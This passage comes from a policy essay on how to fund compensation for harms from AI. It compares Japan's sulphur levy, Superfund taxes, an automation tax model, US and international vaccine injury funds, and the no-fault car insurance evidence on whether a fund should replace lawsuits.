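The evidence that such a high charge deterred pollution is mixed. Matsuno and Ueta compared the charge with the cost of cutting sulphur at power stations in Osaka Prefecture. At the largest, in 1975, the charge alone would have justified cutting emissions only to about 15 cubic metres per kilolitre of fuel. The station emitted 0.95, because its owner had agreed strict limits with the prefecture. By 1980 natural gas, which contains almost no sulphur, had become the station's cheapest fuel, so the station had a reason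 to use it even without the charge or the agreement. The charge seems to have mattered more to small sites, which faced looser rules. From about 1980 it gave them a reason to buy cleaner fuel.

*Air Quality Improvement Structure in Japan with Respect to Sulfur Oxides* (Imura 1988) gives the charge more credit. It attributes the reductions of the 1970s to strict regulation but argues that in the 1980s the rising charge led companies to go beyond the legal standards, especially in designated areas. Matsuno and Ueta reply that this comparison of areas leaves out the effect of local agreements and official pressure. Their own study covers only one prefecture, where the rules were unusually strict, and they accept that the charge may have had more effect elsewhere. Both accounts attribute most of the early reduction to regulation.

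The case for certifying new patients weakened as sulphur pollution fell. By 1981, 98.9 per cent of monitoring points met the national sulphur standard, yet people in the designated areas still developed asthma, as people do everywhere. The government's advisers concluded that air pollution was no longer the main cause. Parliament amended the law in September 1987, and on 1 March 1988 the government cancelled the designation of all 41 areas and stopped certifying new patients. Existing patients kept their benefits. Their number peaked at 107,207 in 1988 and had fallen to 45,739 by 2007, and Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Countermeasures against pollution-related health damage* describes the scheme as still paying them.

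A presumption of causation is easy to defend when pollution causes a large share of cases. It becomes less fair to payers as that share falls, but ending it excludes people whom pollution still harms. Osaka argues that Japan's compensation schemes for pollution have worked badly and that lawsuits have had to make up for their failures. An AI fund for depression among heavy chatbot users would face the same choice about whether to keep the presumption if companies made their products safer.

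The closure left Japan with tens of thousands of patients to support and falling emissions to charge, so it split the charge in two. According to the Japan LP Gas Association's guide to the levy, *汚染負荷量賦課金*, factories pay one part on their emissions from 1982 to 1986 and the other on their emissions in the previous year. Only businesses that already had a qualifying site in April 1987 have to pay.

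A factory can't change what it emitted in 1982, so the historical part of the charge provides steady revenue without affecting what the factory does now. The current part still rewards cleaner production, and the association tells factories that they can greatly reduce the charge by switching to its low-sulphur fuel. An AI fund with long-term claims could use the same division, provided the companies on the historical list stayed in business.

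### Superfund: taxes for the sites nobody else will pay for

The United States has used both lawsuits and taxes to pay for cleaning up land contaminated by hazardous waste. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the companies responsible pay, even if they took reasonable care and the dumping was legal at the time. Some of those companies have disappeared or have no money, so Congress taxed crude oil and 42 chemicals to pay for cleaning up their sites. In 1986 it added a small tax on corporate income.

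Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995. As the fund's reserves ran down, ordinary taxpayers took on more of the cost. Congress later revived two of the taxes. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at twice the old rates, between 44 cents and $9.74 per ton depending on the chemical. The oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, with adjustments for inflation.

The tax of 16.4 cents is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the price of a $70 barrel. A refinery also owes the same amount per barrel whether its waste is secure or leaking into a river. The tax therefore does almost nothing to make companies careful, but it doesn't need to, because the threat of a clean-up bill does that. This fits Shavell's advice to keep liability in full and use a tax for what liability misses. However, the fund pays to clean up land and does not compensate neighbours who fall ill.

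Two states have applied the idea to climate change. Vermont passed a climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York's governor signed one that December. Both laws charge companies responsible for more than one billion tonnes of past greenhouse gas emissions to fund adaptation to a warmer climate. New York set the total at $75 billion over 25 years, divided according to each company's share of the covered emissions, so a company with a 5 per cent share would owe $3.75 billion.

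Like the historical part of Japan's charge, these bills depend on past emissions, which companies can no longer change. In theory, this makes them a reliable source of revenue, but opponents can complain that they punish conduct that was lawful at the time. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued Vermont in December 2024, and a group of states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025. The US Justice Department sued both states in May 2025. The challengers argue, among other things, that federal law governs emissions that cross state borders and precludes such charges.

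### An AI Superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes copying the Vermont law. If AI caused widespread losses, a state would add up the public money spent on recovery and bill the companies that had contributed most to the losses. In one of Frazier's examples, cyberattacks rise over five years and AI developers pay a share of the recovery costs. In another, AI causes unemployment and the bill goes to the large employers that replaced the most workers.

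Frazier compares AI developers to car makers, who are liable for defective designs but not for every bad driver. A developer that can't make its model resistant to serious misuse should not release it. The prospect of having to pay would give developers a reason not to release such a model, without the state having to decide in advance which precautions they should take.

Frazier thinks that dividing the cost of cyberattacks "may be easier than some think" because a few companies dominate the market. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together had 45 foundation models, some with more than 100 million monthly users. Frazier treats models that are both advanced and popular as likely contributors to any widespread problem.

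An AI company's number of users is a poor guide to its responsibility for cyberattacks. In an invented example, a state spends $100 million recovering from a year of attacks. Attacks that used AI account for $40 million of that, but $20 million of this came from attacks that would have succeeded anyway, so AI added the other $20 million. Company A has 90 million users and strong safeguards, while company B has 10 million users and weak ones. Attacks using B's model caused 80% of the added cost. If the state divided the $20 million by number of users, A would pay $18 million and B $2 million, but if it divided the bill by harm, A would pay $4 million and B $16 million.

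The climate laws largely avoid this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a company's share of emissions is a fair measure of its share of the harm. No count of users or models fairly measures a company's share of the harm from cyberattacks. Frazier's list also leaves out Anthropic, as well as the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and run without appearing in a company's user figures.

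The state could do better by investigating a sample of attacks and dividing the bill according to the models it identified. But companies that keep good records might still pay too much, because their models would be easier to identify than those that attackers run on their own machines. The state would also have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI. Frazier calls it "a big assumption" that investigators could trace attacks to advances in AI, and accepts that the scheme depends on dividing the costs fairly and accurately.

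### A rate for replacing workers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) try to derive a tax rate from the harm that job losses cause. They start from the fact that workers are also customers. When a company replaces its staff with AI, it keeps all the savings, but the lost spending hurts every company that sold to those workers. Each company therefore automates too much, even if all of them can see what will happen.

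In their model, the spending lost when AI replaces one worker is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*,

where *w* is the worker's wage, η is the share of lost income that a new job or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. If *N* equal companies share the industry's sales, each one bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss it causes. The best tax per automated job charges it for the rest:

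τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*).

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven companies, AI that costs 30 per cent of a wage, and displaced workers who recover 30 per cent of their lost income. With a wage of $50,000, AI costs $15,000 and saves the company $35,000, while the displaced worker loses $35,000 of income. With λ set at one half, the worker spends $17,500 less on the industry's products. The company loses $2,500 of those sales and its rivals lose the other $15,000, so the tax is $15,000 per job.

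The model also includes the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises with each job a company automates. With the model's values, companies would automate 65 per cent of jobs without the tax and 35 per cent with it. The industry's total profit would be highest at 35 per cent, and every company would be better off. But a company that stopped there alone would lose profit, and an agreement to stop would collapse because each member would gain by breaking it.

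This rate is far higher than any proposed in Congress. If the $15,000 cost of the AI were all spent on tokens, Casar's 2 per cent tax would be $300. The model's rate would double the cost of AI that replaces a worker but add nothing to the cost of the same AI when it helps one.

The tax depends heavily on η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover, which nobody knows for AI. If workers recovered none of it, the tax would be about $21,400 per job, and if they recovered all of it, zero. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the formula would give a subsidy, because companies would then automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would raise η and so reduce the tax over time. In their example, raising η from 30 to 60 per cent would cut the tax to about $8,600.

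There are stronger reasons to doubt the rate. In the basic model, companies produce as much after automating as before, and prices fall because people have less to spend. The remaining customers gain from those lower prices, but the calculation leaves this gain out because it counts only wages and profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar point when they let AI increase output. The model also leaves out central banks, which could respond to a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates.

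The basic model also assumes that business owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that the problem disappears if owners spend a large enough share. With the numbers above, that share is half, the same as for workers. They consider this unrealistic because richer people spend a smaller share of their income. That is a fair reply for consumer goods, but less so for an industry that also sells to businesses that are investing heavily.

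A tax authority would also have to count the jobs that AI had replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. Those might show that a call centre dismissed half its staff after buying an AI system, but a new company that used AI from the start would have no lost jobs to count. They also warn that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad, and they suggest international coordination or a charge at the border.

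### Slowing AI or paying for its effects

The Tax Policy Center warns that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, and the automation tax shows this conflict. Of every 100 jobs that existed before automation, companies would still automate 35 under the $15,000 tax, which would raise $525,000. Those 35 workers would lose $1,225,000 in income, so the tax would cover only 43 per cent of their losses. A tax of $35,000 per job would match each worker's loss, but no company would automate at that rate, so the state would collect nothing.

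Slowing automation and raising revenue conflict only at high rates. In this example, revenue peaks at a tax of $16,250 per job. Below that, a higher rate both slows automation further and raises more money. At $2,500 per job, the government would raise only $150,000, and companies would still automate 60 per cent of jobs. Most of the AI levies now under discussion are in this low range.

A levy that reduces harm can also reduce claims on the fund. If a levy on insecure voice-cloning tools reduced fraud, the fund would need less money as its revenue fell. The Tax Policy Center's warning matters more when costs do not fall along with the taxed activity, as with payments to Japan's existing patients or to workers who have already lost their jobs.

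A government that wants to raise money without slowing AI could tax profits instead. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a profit tax has no effect on automation, because a company that keeps, for example, 70 per cent of its profit still does best by maximising that profit. The Tax Policy Center warns that a tax aimed only at windfall profits might not raise much revenue for years. It would prefer heavier taxes on capital income across the whole economy, such as higher corporate and capital gains taxes.

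## Deciding who is paid and on what proof: vaccine injury funds

Japan's pollution fund paid anyone who had a listed disease and had lived in a designated area for long enough. Since 1988, the United States has applied a more precise test to people who say a vaccine injured them. A levy on each dose pays for the awards.

### Why Congress acted in 1986

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, television programmes, some sensational, about children hurt by vaccines led to a surge of lawsuits. The main target was DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that claimants filed nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third put its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. KFF's *Federal Vaccine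 Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research group, adds that makers that stayed in the market raised their prices.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). It is a no-fault fund, so claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In most cases they must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer.

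Congress created the vaccine injury fund because lawsuits against manufacturers were threatening the supply of vaccines. The case for an AI levy rests on nearly the opposite problem, harms too diffuse to litigate. Vaccine makers accepted a levy in exchange for protection from lawsuits, but AI companies have less reason to want that bargain if few victims can sue them anyway.

### From the injection to the award

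The excise tax on vaccines is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). A flu vaccine is therefore taxed at 75 cents, and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine at $2.25. The money goes into a trust fund at the US Treasury.

The tax does not depend on how often a vaccine injures people. HRSA's *Data & Statistics*, a monthly report from the federal agency that helps run the programme, lists doses and claims for each vaccine. For the years 2006 to 2024, the programme compensated about three claims per million doses for flu vaccines and just over one for MMR, although the MMR tax is three times as high. Many flu claims are for shoulder injuries, which cost less than most others, so the gap in cost is smaller than the gap in claims. Still, the tax serves to raise money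 and gives manufacturers little reason to make a safer vaccine.

Someone who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition against the US health secretary in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within three years of the first symptom. The injury generally has to have lasted more than six months, required both a hospital stay and surgery, or caused death. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), the claimant then submits full medical records, HRSA's medical staff review them, and the Justice Department files the government's response. One of eight special masters, who act as judges, then decides whether the claimant is entitled to payment and, if so, how much.

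Claimants can win most easily by using the injury table, a list of injuries that the programme presumes a vaccine caused if the first symptom appears within a set time. The table covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. For flu vaccines, it includes Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, if symptoms begin between three and 42 days after the injection. A claimant who falls ill on day 20 does not have to prove that the vaccine was the cause, though the government can still defeat the claim by proving a different one. If symptoms begin after day 42, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused them.

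Any such window also catches people who would have fallen ill anyway. If the programme compensates everyone who falls ill within it, the share of cases that the vaccine really caused is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* × *w*),

where *a* is the number of extra cases per million doses, *b* is the number of ordinary cases per million people per year, and *w* is the length of the window in years. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects roughly 15 people per million in an ordinary year, and flu vaccines may cause one or two extra cases per million doses. The window lasts 40 days, so about 1.6 people per million would develop the illness within it by chance. If the vaccine causes 1.5 extra cases, it is responsible for about 48 per cent of the total. Extending the window to a full year would cut that share to 9 per cent, because the programme would pay for about nine times as many coincidences without finding any more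 real injuries.

Claimants who cannot use the table must prove that the vaccine caused their injury. The test comes from *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), the case of a woman who developed inflammation of the optic nerve after a tetanus vaccination. It has three parts:

1. a plausible medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury;
2. a logical sequence of cause and effect in the claimant's own case;
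3. a medically reasonable interval between the vaccination and the first symptoms.

The claimant who fell ill on day 50 might call an immunologist to explain how a vaccine can set off an attack on the nerves. Medical records could help with the second part by ruling out a recent infection, a common trigger of the syndrome. The interval would be the hardest part, because the expert would have to explain why the reaction took longer than the table allows. Claimants have to show only that the vaccine more likely than not caused the illness, and they do not need a published study linking the two. Requiring one would have excluded people with very rare injuries, which few researchers study. But this lenient standard also means that a plausible theory can support a payment for an injury the vaccine did not cause.

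Most cases end without a ruling on that question. Of the 11,050 successful petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, the government conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506, while special masters or judges decided only 534 in the claimant's favour. HRSA stresses that a settlement is not a finding that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people vaccines have harmed.

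A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. Suppose a claimant has $400,000 of medical costs, $150,000 of lost earnings, and pain and suffering that a jury might value at $1 million. The award would be $800,000. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit, which inflation has reduced to about a third of its original value.

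The fund also pays the claimant's lawyers, even if the claim fails, as long as they brought it in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The lawyers may not take a share of the award. This gives people with small claims access to a lawyer, but it has become expensive. By HRSA's figures, legal fees and costs rose from 9 per cent of the fund's payments to claimants and lawyers in fiscal year 2015 to 31 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the average award fell from about $400,000 to about $138,000, partly because more claims concerned shoulder injuries.

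### A surplus and a queue

By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions. The programme had found 13,310 of them eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion. KFF calculates that 77 per cent of the petitions decided between the 2016 and 2025 fiscal years succeeded, compared with 28 per cent in the previous ten years.

The earlier figure includes thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism. The court's special masters heard test cases on several theories, rejected them for lack of evidence of a causal link, and dismissed the backlog, mostly in 2011 and 2012. This was an important test of the programme because the families were sympathetic, the condition was serious, and symptoms often appeared at around the age when children receive vaccines.

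Congress told the special masters to decide petitions within 240 days. They now take two to three years on average, according to HRSA. A 2014 government audit found a longer average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, or three and a half without the autism cases.

The trust fund had $4.7 billion on 30 November 2025. Much of its income now comes from investing money it collected long ago. KFF reports that in the 2025 fiscal year the tax brought in $131 million, investments earned $169 million and refunds added $63 million. Spending was $314 million, so the tax would have covered less than half.

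Claimants wait because the fund is short of people to decide claims. The law limits the number of special masters to eight, although petitions rose from an average of 466 a year between 2005 and 2014 to 1,238 a year between 2015 and 2025. With about 3,400 petitions undecided, each special master has roughly 430. Awards come out of the fund automatically, but Rizek's account of the budget shows that administration is discretionary spending, which Congress has to approve each year. A larger balance therefore doesn't pay for more medical reviewers. The fund has enough money to pay many years of claims at the current rate, although *HHS launches new major vaccine injury initiative*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, refers to a "funding crisis". The designers of an AI fund could avoid this staff shortage by letting the number of claims staff and the budget for them rise automatically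 with the number of claims.

### A fund without a levy

COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate programme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). Congress created it in 2005 because companies might refuse to make emergency vaccines and drugs if they could be sued over them. The programme has no levy, so it depends on Congress for money.

Compensation is also much harder to win. Claimants have only a year to apply, and HRSA's staff decide the claim without a hearing. The programme does not pay for lawyers, and a claimant who loses can ask for another internal review but cannot appeal to a court. Claimants must prove with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. They generally have to seek payment from their health insurer first, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, by the GAO, Congress's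 audit office.

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) records 14,760 claims from 2010 to 1 June 2026, 90 of which the programme had compensated. COVID-19 products accounted for 14,152 of the claims and 60 of those compensated, and 6,745 of the COVID-19 claims were still undecided. The remaining claims involved other products, such as the 2009 swine flu vaccine.

The strict standard of proof explains only part of this record. Of the 7,298 COVID-19 claims that HRSA rejected, about three-quarters failed because the claimant missed the deadline or did not send the medical records. Another 1,457 failed because the claimant did not meet the standard of proof or had no covered injury. Only 109 claims qualified for compensation, about 7 per cent of those that reached the medical question. KFF found that 60 of the first 81 payments were for less than $10,000, though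 one person received $5.9 million for a clotting disorder.

Congress chose the strict standard separately from the funding method, so the absence of a levy did not cause it. A programme could be strict or generous whether it was funded by a levy or by general taxation. But a levy makes it harder for a legislature to promise compensation and then neglect to pay for it.

### Who controls the table?

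In July 2026 the US health department announced plans for a COVID-19 injury table. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reports that the department intended to propose it in November and take comments until January 2027. The notice listed no injuries, but myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is likely to be included because researchers have linked it to the vaccines, mainly in young men. A table would help claimants who have records but struggle to prove the cause, but not the 2,944 people whose claims failed because HRSA did not receive their records.

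Another option is to move COVID-19 vaccines into the older programme. Congress would have to tax them, as it does every vaccine the programme covers. A bill last introduced in the 2022–23 session would have done this and added special masters, but it did not advance. Without more special masters, moving all 6,745 undecided COVID-19 claims into the programme would leave each of the existing eight with about 1,270 cases, roughly three times as many as now.

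Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who would issue the COVID-19 table, founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. He has called the VICP a "morass of inefficiency, favoritism, and outright corruption", a claim for which KFF says there was no evidence. He wants the program to cover more conditions, including autism, and advocates linked to him have suggested adding as many as 300. *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that Kennedy also dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed new ones, many of whom shared his views. In March 2026 a federal court blocked key parts of the changes to vaccine policy.

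Covering autism could bankrupt the fund. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about one in 31 eight-year-olds has the diagnosis. At that rate, more than 100,000 of the children born each year would be diagnosed, while the trust fund's $4.7 billion would pay for only 4,700 awards of $1 million. Vaccines cause no extra cases of autism, so *a* in the earlier formula would be zero and every payment would be for a coincidence. Parents might also reasonably take the payments as a sign that vaccines cause autism.

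The older programme has some protection against this. To change its table, the secretary must consult an advisory commission, publish a proposal, and give the public 180 days to comment. The commission's nine members must include parents or other representatives of injured children, paediatricians, a lawyer for claimants and a lawyer for manufacturers. The secretary doesn't have to take any of these steps for the COVID-19 table. Richard Hughes, a lawyer quoted in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, warns that Kennedy could make a scientifically unsound decision and then argue that no court can review it. Hughes is not neutral, because he represents plaintiffs challenging Kennedy's vaccine policies, according to Epstein Becker Green, the law firm where he is a partner. But he also thinks that a table for COVID-19 vaccines would fit the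 system Congress designed, which makes his warning about how Kennedy could use one more credible.

An injury table can never be purely scientific. HRSA acknowledges that conditions go on it for "both scientific and policy reasons", and someone has to decide how many coincidental injuries to pay for in order to avoid turning away real victims. An AI injury table would involve the same judgement, with wealthy companies pressing for a short list and victims' groups for a long one. Formal consultation slows down good changes as well as bad ones. Officials proposed adding shoulder injuries in 2015, and the change did not take effect until 2017.

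### COVAX and its charge per dose

COVAX, an international scheme, supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, most of which had no compensation fund. Manufacturers would not supply COVAX without protection from lawsuits, so in 2021 the World Health Organization opened a no-fault programme for people in 92 low- and middle-income countries. A charge of ten cents per dose funded the programme, and insurance provided further cover. Donors to COVAX paid the charge, rather than the manufacturers or the people vaccinated.

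A private claims company ran the programme. Claimants applied online for free, without needing a lawyer, and sent medical evidence of a death or serious injury. Awards were based on 12 times the average annual income per person in the claimant's country, adjusted for the severity of the injury. Before that adjustment, the figure would be $12,000 in a country with an average income of $1,000, and $48,000 in one with an average income of $4,000. Tying awards to income kept the programme affordable, but people with the same injury received different amounts depending on their country.

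COVAX could run one fund across dozens of legal systems because it controlled the supply and could attach the same terms to every dose. No organisation has that kind of control over AI models, and anyone can download some of the most capable ones.

### Which AI harms resemble a vaccine injury?

Vaccine funds depend on three kinds of evidence: clinic records of who received which vaccine and when, a doctor's diagnosis of the injury, and research on roughly how common that injury is among people who were not recently vaccinated. The table below gives judgements on whether similar evidence exists for AI harms.

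| Harm | Can the claimant prove exposure to AI? | Can someone confirm the injury? | How common is it without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury during AI-guided medical treatment | Usually, from hospital records | Yes, by diagnosis | Known for many treatments |
| Depression in heavy chatbot users | Yes, if the company keeps and releases its logs | Yes, by diagnosis | Very common |
| Savings lost to a cloned voice | Seldom, because few victims record the call | Yes, from bank records | Common, but poorly measured |
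| Job loss | Sometimes, from the employer's records | Yes | Very common |
| Unfair rejection by a hiring system | Sometimes | Seldom for one applicant | Most applicants fail anyway |
| Lost trust in information | No | No | Unknown |

Medical injuries are the closest match. A hospital could record which system recommended a dose, and a fund could compare the patient's complication with the usual rate for that treatment. But these patients often have a hospital or manufacturer to sue, so they need a fund less than most of the other victims in the table.

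Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that AI strengthens the case for compensating medical injuries without proof of fault, because it is hard to say who was at fault when a doctor follows an AI system's advice. This is a good argument for a fund that covers medical injuries in general, as New Zealand's does. Such a fund can pay claims without anyone establishing whether AI was involved, so the argument is also a reason to doubt that a separate AI levy is necessary.

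Depression in chatbot users passes the first two tests, at least in principle, but it lacks a single date of exposure. A vaccination happens on a particular day, so officials can count forward from it. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every evening for a year is always within about a day of the last exposure, so a time limit would exclude almost nobody. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot caused three of every 13 cases among heavy users. A fund that presumed causation would have to pay all 13, so it would spend $4.33 for every dollar that reached someone the chatbot had harmed. Such a fund might work better for a sudden illness, such as a first psychotic episode, if studies found that cases clustered soon after a sharp increase in use.

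AI products also change much faster than vaccines. Researchers can study the same vaccine for decades, and the US table has had no major revision since 2017. A chatbot may behave quite differently after an update, and its maker might withdraw a version before researchers could establish that it caused an illness. A table could still help that version's past users, but it would be a poor guide to claims from users of the next one.

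Victims of voice-cloning fraud can easily prove their loss and the date of the call, but they can seldom show that the voice was synthetic. The scam itself doesn't prove it, because fraudsters were posing as relatives in trouble long before they could clone a voice. Job losses present the same problem on a larger scale. Lost trust has no identifiable victim and no date of injury to put in a table.

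### Proposals for AI compensation funds

Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi made an early case for an AI fund in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). They note that courts often limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen, so victims may receive nothing when an AI system does something nobody foresaw. In their view, companies also suffer, because they can't predict what a court will decide and so can't estimate the risk of investing. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", funded at least partly by the AI industry, to pay claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court.

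Their model comes from financial regulation, where guarantee schemes repay customers when a bank fails. The comparison is helpful on funding, since banks pay into these schemes whether or not they fail, but less helpful on proof. A failed bank's records show what each customer is owed, and everybody knows when the bank has closed. An AI fund would have to establish both the loss and its cause. The focus on unforeseeable harm makes this harder, because officials can't list an injury in a table before anyone has thought of it. At least at first, each new kind of claim would need individual proof, judged by a standard such as the *Althen* test. Under the COVID-19 programme's much stricter standard, the fund would probably reject most of the people it was meant to help.

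Tran considers vaccine injury schemes as one template for handling AI harms that cross borders, such as those from the medical chatbot built in Southeast Asia on an American model. Pooling the cost internationally would spare patients from suing a foreign developer, but governments would have to agree on who pays, which injuries count and how much compensation each warrants. COVAX had donors to pay. An AI fund would have to collect from companies in rival countries, and the United States has already threatened tariffs over foreign taxes on its technology companies.

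Funds that compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers may be a better model for fraud than vaccine injury funds. In Britain, motor insurers pay a levy to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Victims still have to show that a driver was to blame, but they need not identify the driver. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), an expert group advising the European Commission similarly saw a role for funds when the person responsible is unidentified or uninsured. It also suggested that states might compensate victims of serious cybercrime as they do victims of violent crime.

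AI companies could fairly object that many scam calls do not involve AI, whereas motor insurers can hardly deny that a hit-and-run involved a vehicle. One answer is to pay all victims of a given type of fraud and divide the cost, as Japan did between factories and vehicle owners. If investigators examined a random sample of calls and found AI in 30 per cent of them, the levy could cover 30 per cent of the payments and general taxation the rest. Victims would then have to prove only the fraud and the loss.

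## Deciding whether payment ends the right to sue

Suppose a fund repays a family the savings it lost to a scam that used a cloned voice. A year later, investigators trace the voice to a company that had ignored warnings about its product. Lawmakers who create such a fund have to decide whether the family can still sue. They could have the fund replace lawsuits, require victims to try the fund before suing, or leave victims' existing rights unchanged.

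### Three ways to combine a fund with lawsuits

New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers all personal injuries regardless of fault. In exchange, injured people have no right to sue for damages, according to a briefing from the University of Auckland. The US vaccine injury programme requires most claimants to seek payment from its fund before they can sue, although US law also shields vaccine makers from many suits. In several US states, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries from a car accident whoever was at fault, and the driver can still sue.

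| Option | Payers | Victims | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund replaces lawsuits | Escape damages, but pay for their rivals' harm | Need not prove fault, but lose the chance of full damages and a finding against the company | Hear far fewer cases, but must decide what the bar covers |
| Victims try the fund first | Face fewer suits, but the largest may still come | Keep the right to sue, but wait longer to use it | Hear fewer cases, mostly difficult ones |
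| The fund adds to liability | Pay the levy as well as any damages | Keep every right they had | Hear as many cases as before, and must prevent double payment |

The best-documented benefit of limiting the right to sue is the reduced burden on courts. Many US states with no-fault car insurance let people sue only if their injuries or medical bills pass a threshold. Hammitt and Rolph (1985) estimated in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* that modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants and that the strictest might exclude 90% of them.

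Ending the right to sue may not save levy payers money. No-fault car insurance was supposed to cut costs by keeping cases out of court, but medical claims rose sharply and costs went up, according to a RAND study reported by Insurance Journal (2010). *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that household spending on car insurance fell by 12 per cent after states repealed no-fault. An AI fund would also pay many people who could never have won in court, so it could be expensive even if it ended lawsuits.

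Victims who cannot sue also lose the power to make a company hand over its internal documents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most capable AI, complains that design and safety choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". A no-fault fund does not require victims to prove what happened in those labs, but unless the fund can demand records itself, nobody may ever find out what happened.

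### Why a flat levy weakens caution

Suppose two AI companies each have $1 billion in annual revenue. The careful company's products cause $10 million of harm a year, and the careless company's cause $40 million. A fund that pays for all of it needs a 2.5 per cent levy, so each company pays $25 million. The careful company pays $15 million more than the harm it causes, and the careless one pays $15 million less.

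The careless company could cut its harm to $10 million by spending $20 million a year on safeguards. This would prevent $30 million of harm, so it would be worthwhile for society, and also for the company if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. Under the flat levy, however, total claims would fall to $20 million and each company's payment to $10 million. The rival would get half of the benefit, so the careless company would save only $15 million and would not buy the safeguards.

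With ten equal companies, each would save only ten cents for every dollar of harm it prevented. If the legislature fixed the rate in advance, a company would save nothing. In the two-company example, the careful company also has a reason to take less care. If dropping a safety check saved it $5 million and caused $8 million of extra harm, its levy would rise by only $4 million.

Now suppose victims can sue successfully for half of the harm, and the fund pays for the rest. The $20 million safeguards would save the careless company $15 million in damages and $7.5 million in levy payments, so the company would buy them. If the law barred those suits and the fund paid for everything, the safeguards would again save the company only $15 million, and it would not buy them.

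In this example, the company becomes less careful because it can no longer be sued, not because it pays the levy. Where nobody could have sued anyway, a flat levy doesn't encourage caution, but ending the right to sue does little to reduce it.

### What happened when states limited lawsuits

No-fault car insurance provides the best evidence on whether fewer lawsuits lead to more accidents. By 1975, 16 US states had adopted it. Most of them made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could itself have made drivers less careful.

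Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tried to separate the two effects using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. To isolate the effect of no-fault, they compared it with compulsory insurance under ordinary liability, and left out states that had added no-fault benefits without limiting lawsuits. They allowed for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and unemployment. No-fault increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide.

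States chose whether to adopt no-fault, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Cohen and Dehejia found that recent changes in traffic deaths did not predict adoption. They also found more deaths where the limits on suing were stricter, as one would expect if the limits were the cause. But when they looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the much smaller sample.

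Researchers disagree about whether no-fault insurance increases road deaths. Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that it did, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984), a study for the US Department of Transportation, compared accident rates before and after the change in the 16 no-fault states with those in the other 34. Trends in fatal accidents differed by only about 0.7 per cent between the two groups, but the test could detect only differences of more than about 7 per cent, so it could easily have missed an increase of 6 per cent.

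*The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) covers 1982 to 1994 and allows for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted no-fault. It too finds higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault. Overall, the evidence points to a modest increase in deaths, but it isn't conclusive.

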